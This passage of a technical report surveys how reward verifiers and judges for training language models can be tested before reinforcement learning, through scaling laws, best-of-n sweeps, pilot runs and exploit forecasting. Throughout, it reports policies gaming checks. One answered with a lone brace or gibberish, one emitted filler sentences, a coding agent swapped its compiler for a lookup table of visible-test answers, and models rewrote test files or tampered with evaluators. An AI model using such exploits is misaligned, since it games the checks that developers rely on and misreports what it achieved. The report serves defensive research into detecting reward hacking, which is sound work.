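| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
| 36 | out of reach | −3.00 | 1.02 |

The best-of-n gain is 0.75 at both 1 nat and 9 nats, so a developer who measured at only one of these points could not tell whether more pressure would help or do harm. Near its peak, the reinforcement-learning gain varies by only 0.07 between 9 and 36 nats, so a developer with a noisy reference verifier would struggle to locate the peak.

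The two columns also show that the same KL can correspond to different amounts of optimisation pressure. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it overoptimised more slowly per nat. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked higher. The proxy score is therefore a better common axis than KL for comparing a best-of-n test with a training run.

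They also analysed the effect of pure noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score raises the gold score and the noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gap between the scores widens but the gold score doesn't fall. A fall therefore suggests a different cause, such as the proxy rewarding a feature that tracks quality only in ordinary outputs. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond it.

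The laws come from a synthetic setting in which the gold model and the proxies shared an architecture and no policy could deliberately manipulate its proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold for models that can. They also could not find a good formula for the proxy score, so the laws predict the true score better than they predict the gap between the two scores.

### Later work on the same curve

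Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, but they can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such algorithms on a summarisation task, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Performance again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a loose constraint performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

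The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve more than they support either formula. For DPO and one of the other algorithms, the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses had little or no relation to the quality of what it wrote, so a developer could not have used this training statistic to detect the decline.

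How far a reward model can withstand optimisation should also depend on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of preference comparisons, $K$ the KL budget and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

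$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons cannot justify moving further, so the safe budget grows roughly with $\log(pM)$. If 1% of responses are relevant, 30,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 8.7. Ten times as much data therefore adds 2.3 nats and raises the limit on the gain by only 17%.

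To test the predicted dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score grew almost exactly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), although $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

These fits describe the height of the peak, so they support the KL budget rule only indirectly. The experiments increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more data from that of more varied data. They also selected or reweighted fixed samples without training a policy. The logarithm is the useful part for a developer, because it means that collecting more preferences is a slow way to make a reward model safe for a much longer run.

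### How far best-of-n can go

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. That output wins only if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs. The average of $\log u$ over winners is $-1/n$, which gives

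$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Even the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used reach only 10 nats. The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score. Ties weaken the selection, so in general the formula gives a maximum.

Since $u$ is at most 1, best-of-n can multiply the probability of any single output by at most n. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in a million attempts, best-of-n with n = 1,000 can select it on at most 0.1% of tasks. Training has no such limit, because each update changes the policy that produces the next outputs.

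### The accuracy limit for a pass-or-fail verifier

A pass-or-fail verifier gives every accepted output the same score, so best-of-n amounts to resampling until something passes. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs on a task that are correct, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ again be the false-positive and false-negative rates. Correct outputs pass with probability $(1-\rho^-)p$ and wrong ones with probability $\rho^+(1-p)$. However many samples the developer draws, the chance that the accepted one is correct is

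$$\frac{(1-\rho^-)\,p}{(1-\rho^-)\,p + \rho^+(1-p)}$$

Take a verifier that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones.

| Correct before selection | Correct after resampling until a pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |

Youden's J is 0.90 in all three rows, so the verifier has not become worse at distinguishing correct outputs from wrong ones. On hard tasks, wrong outputs outnumber correct ones by so much that the small share of wrong outputs the verifier accepts makes up most of the accepted set.

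The same example shows how tied scores limit the optimisation pressure. When 10% of outputs are correct, the verifier accepts 14% of all outputs. Resampling until an output passes can at most restrict the policy to that 14%, a divergence of $\log(1/0.14) \approx 1.97$ nats. With n = 1,000, the formula for untied scores gives 5.91 nats, but here extra samples add almost nothing once one has passed.

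Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that false positives cap the accuracy of resampling, however many samples are drawn. They resampled solutions to two sets of Python problems until one passed the original tests, then checked that solution with a much larger test suite. Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, even with unlimited samples.

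They also found that the share of false positives rises with the number of attempts, even though the verifier stays the same and the samples are independent. Easy tasks pass early, so later passes come mostly from hard ones. In their simplified model, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of samples correct, and the rest are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. As a result, about 84% of the programs that pass at the first attempt are correct, but only 72% are once every task has produced a pass. A developer who raises n should therefore report results by task difficulty, because otherwise a change in which tasks produce the passes will look like a change in the verifier.

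Stroebl and colleagues trace much of the effect to a subset of tasks with poor tests. Strengthening those tests may therefore raise the limit more than making small improvements to the tests for every task.

### Whether best-of-n can replace training as a test

Best-of-n takes no training and leaves every output available for inspection, so it would be a convenient test if it exposed the same faults. The best evidence that it can comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which studies judges that see no reference answer. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then used DPO to train it towards the answers it had accepted. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured by exact comparison with the answer key, stayed near 20%.

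Accuracy was so low because the answer format suppressed the model's reasoning. Zhou suppressed it deliberately, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the models could reason and got 76% to 88% of answers correct before training, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points.

The inflation reappeared without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, and the same model judged them without running them. As the number of programs to select from (n) rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. With a larger judge from the same family, the gap at n = 16 was still 38 points.

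Best-of-n was also the more repeatable test, giving similar gaps with fresh sets of programs. But when Zhou repeated the self-play training with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate inflated in only three of five runs, so one clean training run would have been weak evidence that the judge was sound.

One weakness of the comparison is that the training experiments used school mathematics, while the selection experiments used code and competition mathematics, mostly with different models. The experiments show that both methods can expose a judge that rewards plausibility, but not that the gap at n = 16 predicts the gap after training on the same tasks.

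Other evidence suggests that small training runs sometimes do little more than select among the kinds of program a model already writes. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained small coding models against tests known to accept some wrong programs. In the main experiment, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow, and the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training. If training only favours errors that are already common, sampling from the model before training should reveal them. Zhang limits this conclusion to short runs on models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

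Longer training can end with better or worse results than best-of-n. It can end better because training can raise the share of correct outputs, while best-of-n always draws from the same policy. With random errors and a positive J, the accuracy limit for resampling then rises as the policy improves. Training can end worse because an exploit it reinforces on one task may spread to others, as the "python" habit did, whereas best-of-n selects separately on each task. Best-of-n and deliberate attacks also use far fewer samples than training does, so they can miss rare exploits.

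A bad result from best-of-n sampling is a good reason to postpone training, but a clean result rules out only exploits that the starting policy already produces often enough to show up in the samples.

### More capable models and longer tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a range of reinforcement-learning environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* and, as Gao and colleagues note, found phase transitions in some of them. At a phase transition, behaviour changes abruptly as the agent becomes more capable, so a smooth trend among weaker agents may not continue in stronger ones.

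Results for language models seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models overoptimised less, but in their setting the policy is also the implicit reward model, so a larger policy also means a better reward model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed, fewer were wrong when they came from stronger models.

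The last two findings are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong outputs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 15% of its wrong outputs pass. If all correct outputs pass, 17% of the weak model's accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's. But on harder tasks, which are the ones a developer would want to train the strong model on, it is also right only 20% of the time, and 38% of its accepted outputs are wrong. Error rates measured with an older model therefore do not carry over to a new one, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring them again whenever the generator changes.

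*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on task length. It gave coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests. No training took place, but an outer search repeatedly prompted the agents to improve their programs, which also applies optimisation pressure.

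All the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Program length predicts the gap only roughly ($R^2$ of 0.21). Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but no model had a gap of zero.

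More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and the largest gaps often grew. In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version computed a fingerprint of each visible test program and looked up the stored answer in a table of 2,900 lines. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

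Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. In one database, for example, the grouping function could not find columns that a join had added. *SpecBench* counts both as reward hacking, although an honest agent that lacked the skill to combine the features would produce the same gap. Adding tests of combined features distinguished between these explanations on some tasks. The gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, which suggests that the agents could do the work once the tests required it, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. Under either explanation, the visible tests overstated what the agents had built, and a verifier that does well on short tasks may overstate much more on long ones.

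### A protocol for a pressure sweep

These results suggest a sweep that a developer can run before any training. The sizes below are only a reasonable starting point.

1. **Choose the tasks.** Take about 300 that cover the range of difficulty and length in the planned run, including some that the starting policy rarely solves.
2. **Sample once.** Draw 1,024 outputs per task from the policy that will be trained, with the sampling settings of the planned run, and keep them in random order. Score all of them with the verifier exactly as training will use it.
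3. **Select at six levels.** For n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, keep the highest-scoring of the first n outputs. Break ties at random, because a rule such as keeping the shortest output would add a preference of its own.
4. **Score the winners.** Give the selected outputs to the reference verifier. Each task has at most six different winners, so the sweep needs at most 1,800 reference verdicts.
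5. **Change the other dials.** Repeat the sweep with a more capable model, and then with longer tasks, while keeping the verifier fixed.

Step 2 produces about 307,000 outputs, roughly a thirtieth of the number generated in one pass of a run like DeepSeekMath's. If the reference verdict is pass or fail, the standard error at each level is at most 2.9 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring levels could be sampling noise.

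For each winner, the developer should log the nominal reward, the reference score, the task's difficulty, the output's length, and whether the winner tied for first place. Two plots are useful. The first shows both scores against $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, computed from n if ties are rare. The second shows the reference score against the nominal reward, for later comparison with training. Both plots need separate curves for easy and hard tasks.

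| Shape | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score falls while nominal reward rises | Overoptimisation of a systematic fault | Read the winners, repair the verifier and repeat |
| Reference score stays flat while nominal reward rises | Selection for plausible errors, as with Zhou's judges | Treat as a failure, even without a fall |
| Both rise, but the reference rises more slowly | Possibly just noise in the scores | Continue to higher n and watch for a bend |
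| Nominal reward jumps on a few tasks | A rare exploit has entered the sample | Search the other outputs for the same trick |
| Nominal reward reaches its maximum at small n | A pass-or-fail verifier has run out of pressure | Use harder tasks |
| The gap widens with model capability or task length | The verifier covers too little of the harder work | Extend the tests before training on such tasks |

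If the reference score is still rising at n = 1,024, the developer can fit the best-of-n law and estimate the peak as $\alpha/2\beta$. An estimate far outside the measured range is unreliable, because the data barely constrain $\beta$ until the curve begins to bend. The developer can then either draw more samples, with each further nat requiring about 2.7 times as many, or move on to a small training run.

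## Pilot runs and whether earlier tests predict them

A pilot run is a small training run in which a reference verifier scores some of the outputs alongside the verifier under test. Unlike in an audit or a best-of-n sweep, the verifier's errors can change what the policy writes next. A pilot run also takes much more computation, so developers would save a lot of computation if they could skip it for verifiers that did well in the earlier tests. A few studies have used both kinds of test on the same verifiers, and their results seem at first to conflict.

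### Building a pilot run

The pilot run has to use exactly the verifier planned for the large run, including its prompt, its extraction settings and the reward it gives when it crashes. The update rule, group size and KL penalty should also match, because they affect how strongly training reinforces an accepted output. The developer can save computation by using a smaller policy, fewer tasks and fewer steps.

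At each saved checkpoint, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, had the policy answer 1,000 questions drawn from the training data and compared the training reward with a reference score based on GPT-4o's verdicts. With 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, the standard error of the reference score is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points would be unlikely to come from sampling error alone.

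GPT-4o agreed closely with two human markers on 200 ordinary responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. But in the null-output tests described earlier, it accepted an average of 14.6% of responses that contained no answer. Someone should therefore read a few of the outputs that both verifiers accept.

A second policy, trained on a better reward, makes the pilot easier to interpret. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on an exploitable reward and another on the true reward. The second run shows how much the policy could have learned, so the difference between the two final scores estimates the regret. Without the second run, a low reference score might only mean that the tasks were too hard. If the reference verifier is too slow to score every rollout, a hardened version of the tested verifier can provide the reward for the second run.

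The pilot also needs several random seeds, because the same fault can ruin one run but not the next. If a fault ruins one run in five, five runs will all look clean about a third of the time, and it takes 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Few developers can run that many, so a clean pilot mainly rules out faults that policies find in most runs. Small average effects are also hard to establish with few seeds. Zhang points out that an exact test on five pairs of runs cannot give a p-value below 0.031, even if all five differences have the same sign.

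The length of the pilot is harder to choose. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang in which a policy's early attempts to tamper with its evaluator failed, the policy went back to honest work, and later attempts succeeded. A pilot that ended while the policy was working honestly would have appeared to show no problem. The policy was most likely to return to tampering when honest work earned little reward.

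At a minimum, the developer should log both rewards, the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end, and the share of invalid responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend all of these and advise reporting both the final checkpoint and the best one. Response lengths and the share of identical responses take almost no computation to record, and a sudden change in either is a good reason to read the outputs.

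### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues wanted a verifier that rejected fewer correct mathematical answers. They combined a rule-based checker with a small language model, which judged only the answers the rules had rejected. One version used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B unmodified, and another used a copy fine-tuned on about 20,000 of the model's own judgements, chosen because they matched GPT-4o's.

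They measured precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts), then trained Qwen2.5-7B against each version without a KL penalty.

| Measurement | Original model | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on answers the rules rejected | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Recall on the same answers | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Average success of 13 attack patterns | 12.3% | 18.8% |
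| Training reward and reference reward | Stayed close | Separated at about iteration 450 |
| Policy's best average benchmark score | 58.3 | 58.1 |

The fine-tuned copy scored higher on both measures of accuracy, but the policy learned to exploit it. At about iteration 450, the training reward rose sharply while the reference reward did not. Benchmark accuracy then fell and training collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of random characters. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only the brace. In its reasoning, the verifier treated this as a set containing 0.3, and it accepted the answer.

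In the last row of the table, the policy's best score was within 0.2 points of the other run's and 3 points above the 55.1 reached with the rules alone. Best scores alone would not have shown the collapse, so the final checkpoint matters too.

After the collapse, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of false answer, including stray symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and confident claims to be correct, and tried them on about 471 problems. The fine-tuned copy accepted more of them on average than the original model did. For example, it accepted fake system messages 32.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the original. An adversarial test would therefore have ranked the two verifiers correctly, unlike the accuracy test.

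The adversarial test would have been less useful for predicting the exploit. Fine-tuning had cut the success rate of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy used. This is probably because the rate is an average over random strings, and a policy needs only a few that work reliably. A string that worked one time in ten would earn less reward than trying to solve the problem, for most of these problems. It is also unclear why the policy did not exploit the original model, which accepted gibberish more often. The comparison has only one run per verifier, so chance may have played a part.

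Among the ten model-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested, those with higher precision tended to accept slightly fewer of the false answers, so these results also don't show that accuracy makes a verifier easier to fool. The rank correlation from their published figures is about −0.4, which is weak evidence with only ten verifiers. The two most robust verifiers were versions of xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. None of the 13 patterns fooled either version more than 1.1% of the time, and the larger one also had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78.

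Each iteration used 1,024 questions with eight attempts at each, so the policy had produced about 3.7 million outputs before the rewards separated. A run took about three days on 32 H100 processors. A pilot of 300 iterations would have ended before the separation, and the verifier would have appeared more accurate than its predecessor and in agreement with the reference.

### A process reward model that withstood a gradient attack

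Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, at three levels of pressure. They first edited solutions or their questions and measured how the score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution changed the score by at most 0.04 on average. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted it, lowered the score by an average of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.45 for a Skywork model of the same size. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered it by 0.78 for the Qwen model and 0.15 for the Skywork model. The Qwen model looks clearly better on these two tests.

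At the second level, they used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to 2024 AIME problems. They then tried the same tokens on eight flawed solutions to 2025 problems. Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using a process reward model as the only source of reward.

| Test | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
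| Score of the flawed solutions | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Score with 100 optimised tokens | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Change on the 2025 solutions | +0.62 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Reward reached in training | Above 0.8 | No training run | 1.0 |
| Accuracy in training | 4% at most | No training run | Fell to 0% |

The Qwen model resisted the gradient attack completely, but in training it failed faster and more thoroughly than the small Skywork model. Within 100 steps, its reward had reached the maximum and the policy was answering every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

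The scoring rule explains both results. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the Qwen model's score for the whole solution, because the model is designed to find the first wrong step. The gradient attack added text to a flawed solution but left the flawed steps in place, so they could still keep the score low. In training, the policy could avoid wrong steps altogether by writing a single sentence with no mathematics, so nothing lowered its score.

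The attack was also weak evidence of robustness. It used only eight solutions, and with the Qwen model the search ended with a lower score than it started with, which suggests that the search worked badly. A much simpler test would probably have found the fault. The policy settled on a generic opening sentence, which any set of null outputs should include, but the first test only edited complete solutions.

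Process reward models have also failed on tasks easier than the AIME problems used in the training test. Gupta and Joshi report that when Agrawal and colleagues used one to score whole responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.11% to 31.16%. This result matters because one could object that the training test was unfair. Its policy was small and the AIME problems were far too hard for it (an accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one of the 30 problems set each year), so honest work earned almost nothing and any exploit would have earned more.

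### Leaky tests that did no measurable harm

Zhang's comparison of weak and extended code tests had a much milder result. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the tasks, the number of runs and the criterion for harm before collecting data. Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python problems from MBPP for 400 steps, with five seeds. One set of runs used the original tests for the reward, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same.

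Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model. Among the programs that passed a problem's original tests, the share that failed the extended tests was the problem's leakiness. This audit took one round of sampling and predicted well which problems would produce false rewards. The rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its share of false positives among rewarded programs during training was 0.80, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed it. In two other model families, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

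Training with the original tests gave a training reward 8.37 points higher than training with the extended tests, but on problems outside the training set the two sets of policies differed by only 0.20 points. The 95% upper limit on the loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen as the largest acceptable loss.

This result is limited because both sets of policies improved by less than 3 points on the held-out problems, about 2 on average, which left little improvement for the leaky tests to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points would have been about a third of that gain. In the *Arctic-SWE* experiment described earlier, where every training task had a known fault and the model was larger, strengthening the tests raised the final score by more than 3 points.

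The small change in the policy also made forecasting easier. The audit measured the untrained model's false positives and the training logs measured those of nearly the same model, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. However, the audit missed false positives on 74 problems, which the training outputs later exposed, because its sample of 16 programs per problem was too small to reveal them.

Zhang also ran the 800-step experiment mentioned earlier, in which false positives did not become more common. It covered the other two model families, with three seeds each. The result is good evidence for one family, but for the other the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

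### Why these results are compatible

As with error rates, a good result in a static audit carries over to training only if the policy keeps producing outputs like those in the audit. In Zhang's experiment, the policy kept writing the same kinds of program, so the audit remained accurate. In the other two studies, the policy began producing outputs that the tests had not included, such as a lone brace or a solution with no steps.

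The policy's tendency to move in this way seems to depend largely on whether one exploit works on many tasks. An opening brace can earn the reward on any mathematics problem, so each success makes the same answer more likely on all the others. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests, however, will usually fail another's. Zhang found 55 confirmed wrong programs on the problem with the largest persistent source of false rewards, and no two were the same. Training could make such errors somewhat more common on that problem, but there was no single exploit to reinforce across problems.

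This also suggests giving the most weight to static tests that can find exploits that work across tasks, such as the null-output tests. Finding such an exploit is a strong reason to repair the verifier before training. A leak confined to particular tasks is less urgent and can often be fixed locally. In Zhang's experiment, for example, repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half the false positives.

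Good results are less reliable than bad ones because they apply only to the kinds of output tested. Even bad results may not predict harm. The search described earlier found strings that fooled Omni-Judge on almost every problem, but the small policy trained against that verifier never discovered them.

### Accuracy benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks that measure how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and the way researchers measured accuracy affected how well it predicted policy performance. Accuracy alone also did not fully capture overoptimisation.

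For example, two reward models could each rank 85% of pairs correctly but make different kinds of mistakes. If one model's mistakes are all on pairs of nearly equal quality, a policy trained against it loses little. If the other's mistakes come from preferring answers with invented citations, a policy trained against it will learn to invent citations. The benchmark gives both models the same score because it counts all mistakes equally.

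Gupta and Joshi collect other results that fit this picture. On RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models but trained better policies. In mathematics, xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify as a classifier but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi also cite a theoretical result that the accuracy a policy can reach depends on the verifier's behaviour at false-positive rates close to zero. A small benchmark contains very few examples from that region.

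A developer can therefore use benchmark accuracy to rule out poor candidates, but it's a weak basis for choosing between good ones. For that choice, they would learn more by running the pressure sweep on each candidate and then training a small policy against the best two or three.

### Forecasting exploits before they appear

A pilot run detects an exploit once the policy uses it. The research group EleutherAI tried to forecast exploits earlier, while they were still too rare to see in ordinary samples. It used djinn, a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has a verifier with one deliberate flaw, and a secure verifier checks whether the program is correct.

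The method is importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by making it more common and then correcting for the change. EleutherAI began the model's reasoning with a few words likely to lead to an exploit, then let the model finish. If $y$ is the opening, $p(y)$ is its probability under the model being studied and $q(y)$ its probability under the source of the openings, then

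$$P(\text{exploit}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,E(y)\right]$$

where $E(y)$ is 1 if the completed attempt is an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the source produces a certain opening once in 100 attempts, the model itself would write it once in a million, and 40% of the completions are exploits. This opening contributes $0.01 \times 0.0001 \times 0.4$ to the estimate, or 4 in 10 million. Sampling the model directly would take about 2.5 million attempts to see one such exploit.

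The openings must be natural for the model, or their probabilities are too small to be useful. EleutherAI therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, had it generate reasoning, and used the first words of that reasoning as openings. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from this copy led to an exploit 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were also less probable under the model.

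EleutherAI gradually taught GPT-OSS-20B to exploit verifiers by fine-tuning it on examples. EleutherAI then compared the estimates with the rates it found by sampling the model thousands of times.

| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 44% | 110% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of about 100 to 100,000. A run that produced 9.2 million outputs, as one pass of DeepSeekMath's did, would probably contain no exploits at the first estimated rate but about 2,700 at the measured rate. The estimates became reasonable only when exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling. Some later estimates exceeded 100%, which can happen when a few samples receive very large weights.

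EleutherAI found the explanation in the model's reasoning. The openings all pointed towards a deliberate exploit, so the method estimated the probability of deliberate exploits, but most early exploits looked like accidents caused by ordinary bad code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits came from reasoning that never mentioned cheating or bypassing anything. By checkpoint 44, this had fallen to 16.7%.

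The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI used this trend to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. They measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that a kind of exploit that emerged had scored higher than one that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. With openings written by Claude, it was 0.27 and 0.52.

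However, the perfect score came from an easy test with 16 cases. Of the ten cases in which no exploit emerged, only two came from the model that had learned to exploit verifiers. The other eight came from models trained on other data, so, as EleutherAI acknowledges, the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that was not. The test also used supervised fine-tuning throughout, so nobody yet knows whether the ranking would hold in reinforcement learning, where a policy may find exploits that no one has listed.

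### Policies that do not find the exploit

EleutherAI had used fine-tuning partly because it could not get reinforcement learning to produce enough exploits. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes training Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on problems with exploitable verifiers, using various settings and mixes of exploits. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent exploits in that gap were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the tests had missed.

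A developer who used one of these models for a pilot could have concluded that the verifiers were safe, although each had a known flaw and the problem description hinted at how to exploit it. Model family made a large difference. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B found about 35% of new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used them about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%.

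Another experiment suggests that Qwen models are not generally reluctant to exploit verifiers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment based on an arithmetic game in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, which it can alter. A separate program computes the true reward by evaluating the expression, so any case where the test passes but the expression is wrong counts as hacking.

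According to Gupta and Joshi, two of eight models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward levelled off. In the experiment mentioned at the start of the report, six models had first learned from examples containing a little hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, began to hack, and hacking reached 80% to 90% of their outputs. Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all.

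Qwen models were therefore less inclined to hack than the others in one environment and the quickest to hack in the other. The model versions, exploits and training all differed, so these experiments cannot show which difference mattered. No model family is therefore a safe default for a pilot. It helps to use two families and to include a positive control, meaning a few tasks with an easy, known exploit. If the policy never uses the easy exploit, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the verifier is sound. EleutherAI planned to study such tasks as "canaries" that give early warning of hacking. The developer should discard the policy after the pilot, because it may have learned the exploit.

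### What a small pilot shows about a larger policy

A pilot run with a small policy can show that an exploit exists and that ordinary training can find it. If the exploit takes no skill, as with an opening brace, a larger policy could also produce it. Whether training would reinforce it depends on how much reward the larger policy earns from honest work. When a small policy fails nearly every task, training has little to reinforce except the exploit, so the pilot can overstate the risk for the larger policy. The developer can reduce this bias by choosing pilot tasks that the small policy solves about as often as the large policy is expected to solve its own.

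Information about where a verifier is weak also transfers fairly well. Zhang found that the leakiness of individual problems correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between three model families, and the untrained models often made the same characteristic mistakes. However, the effect of the leaky tests on individual held-out problems did not transfer, with a correlation of −0.22 between the two families Zhang compared. A pilot can therefore help a developer decide which tests to repair, but it gives a poor estimate of how much another model would lose if nobody repaired them. All three of Zhang's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so even the first result may not hold for much larger models.

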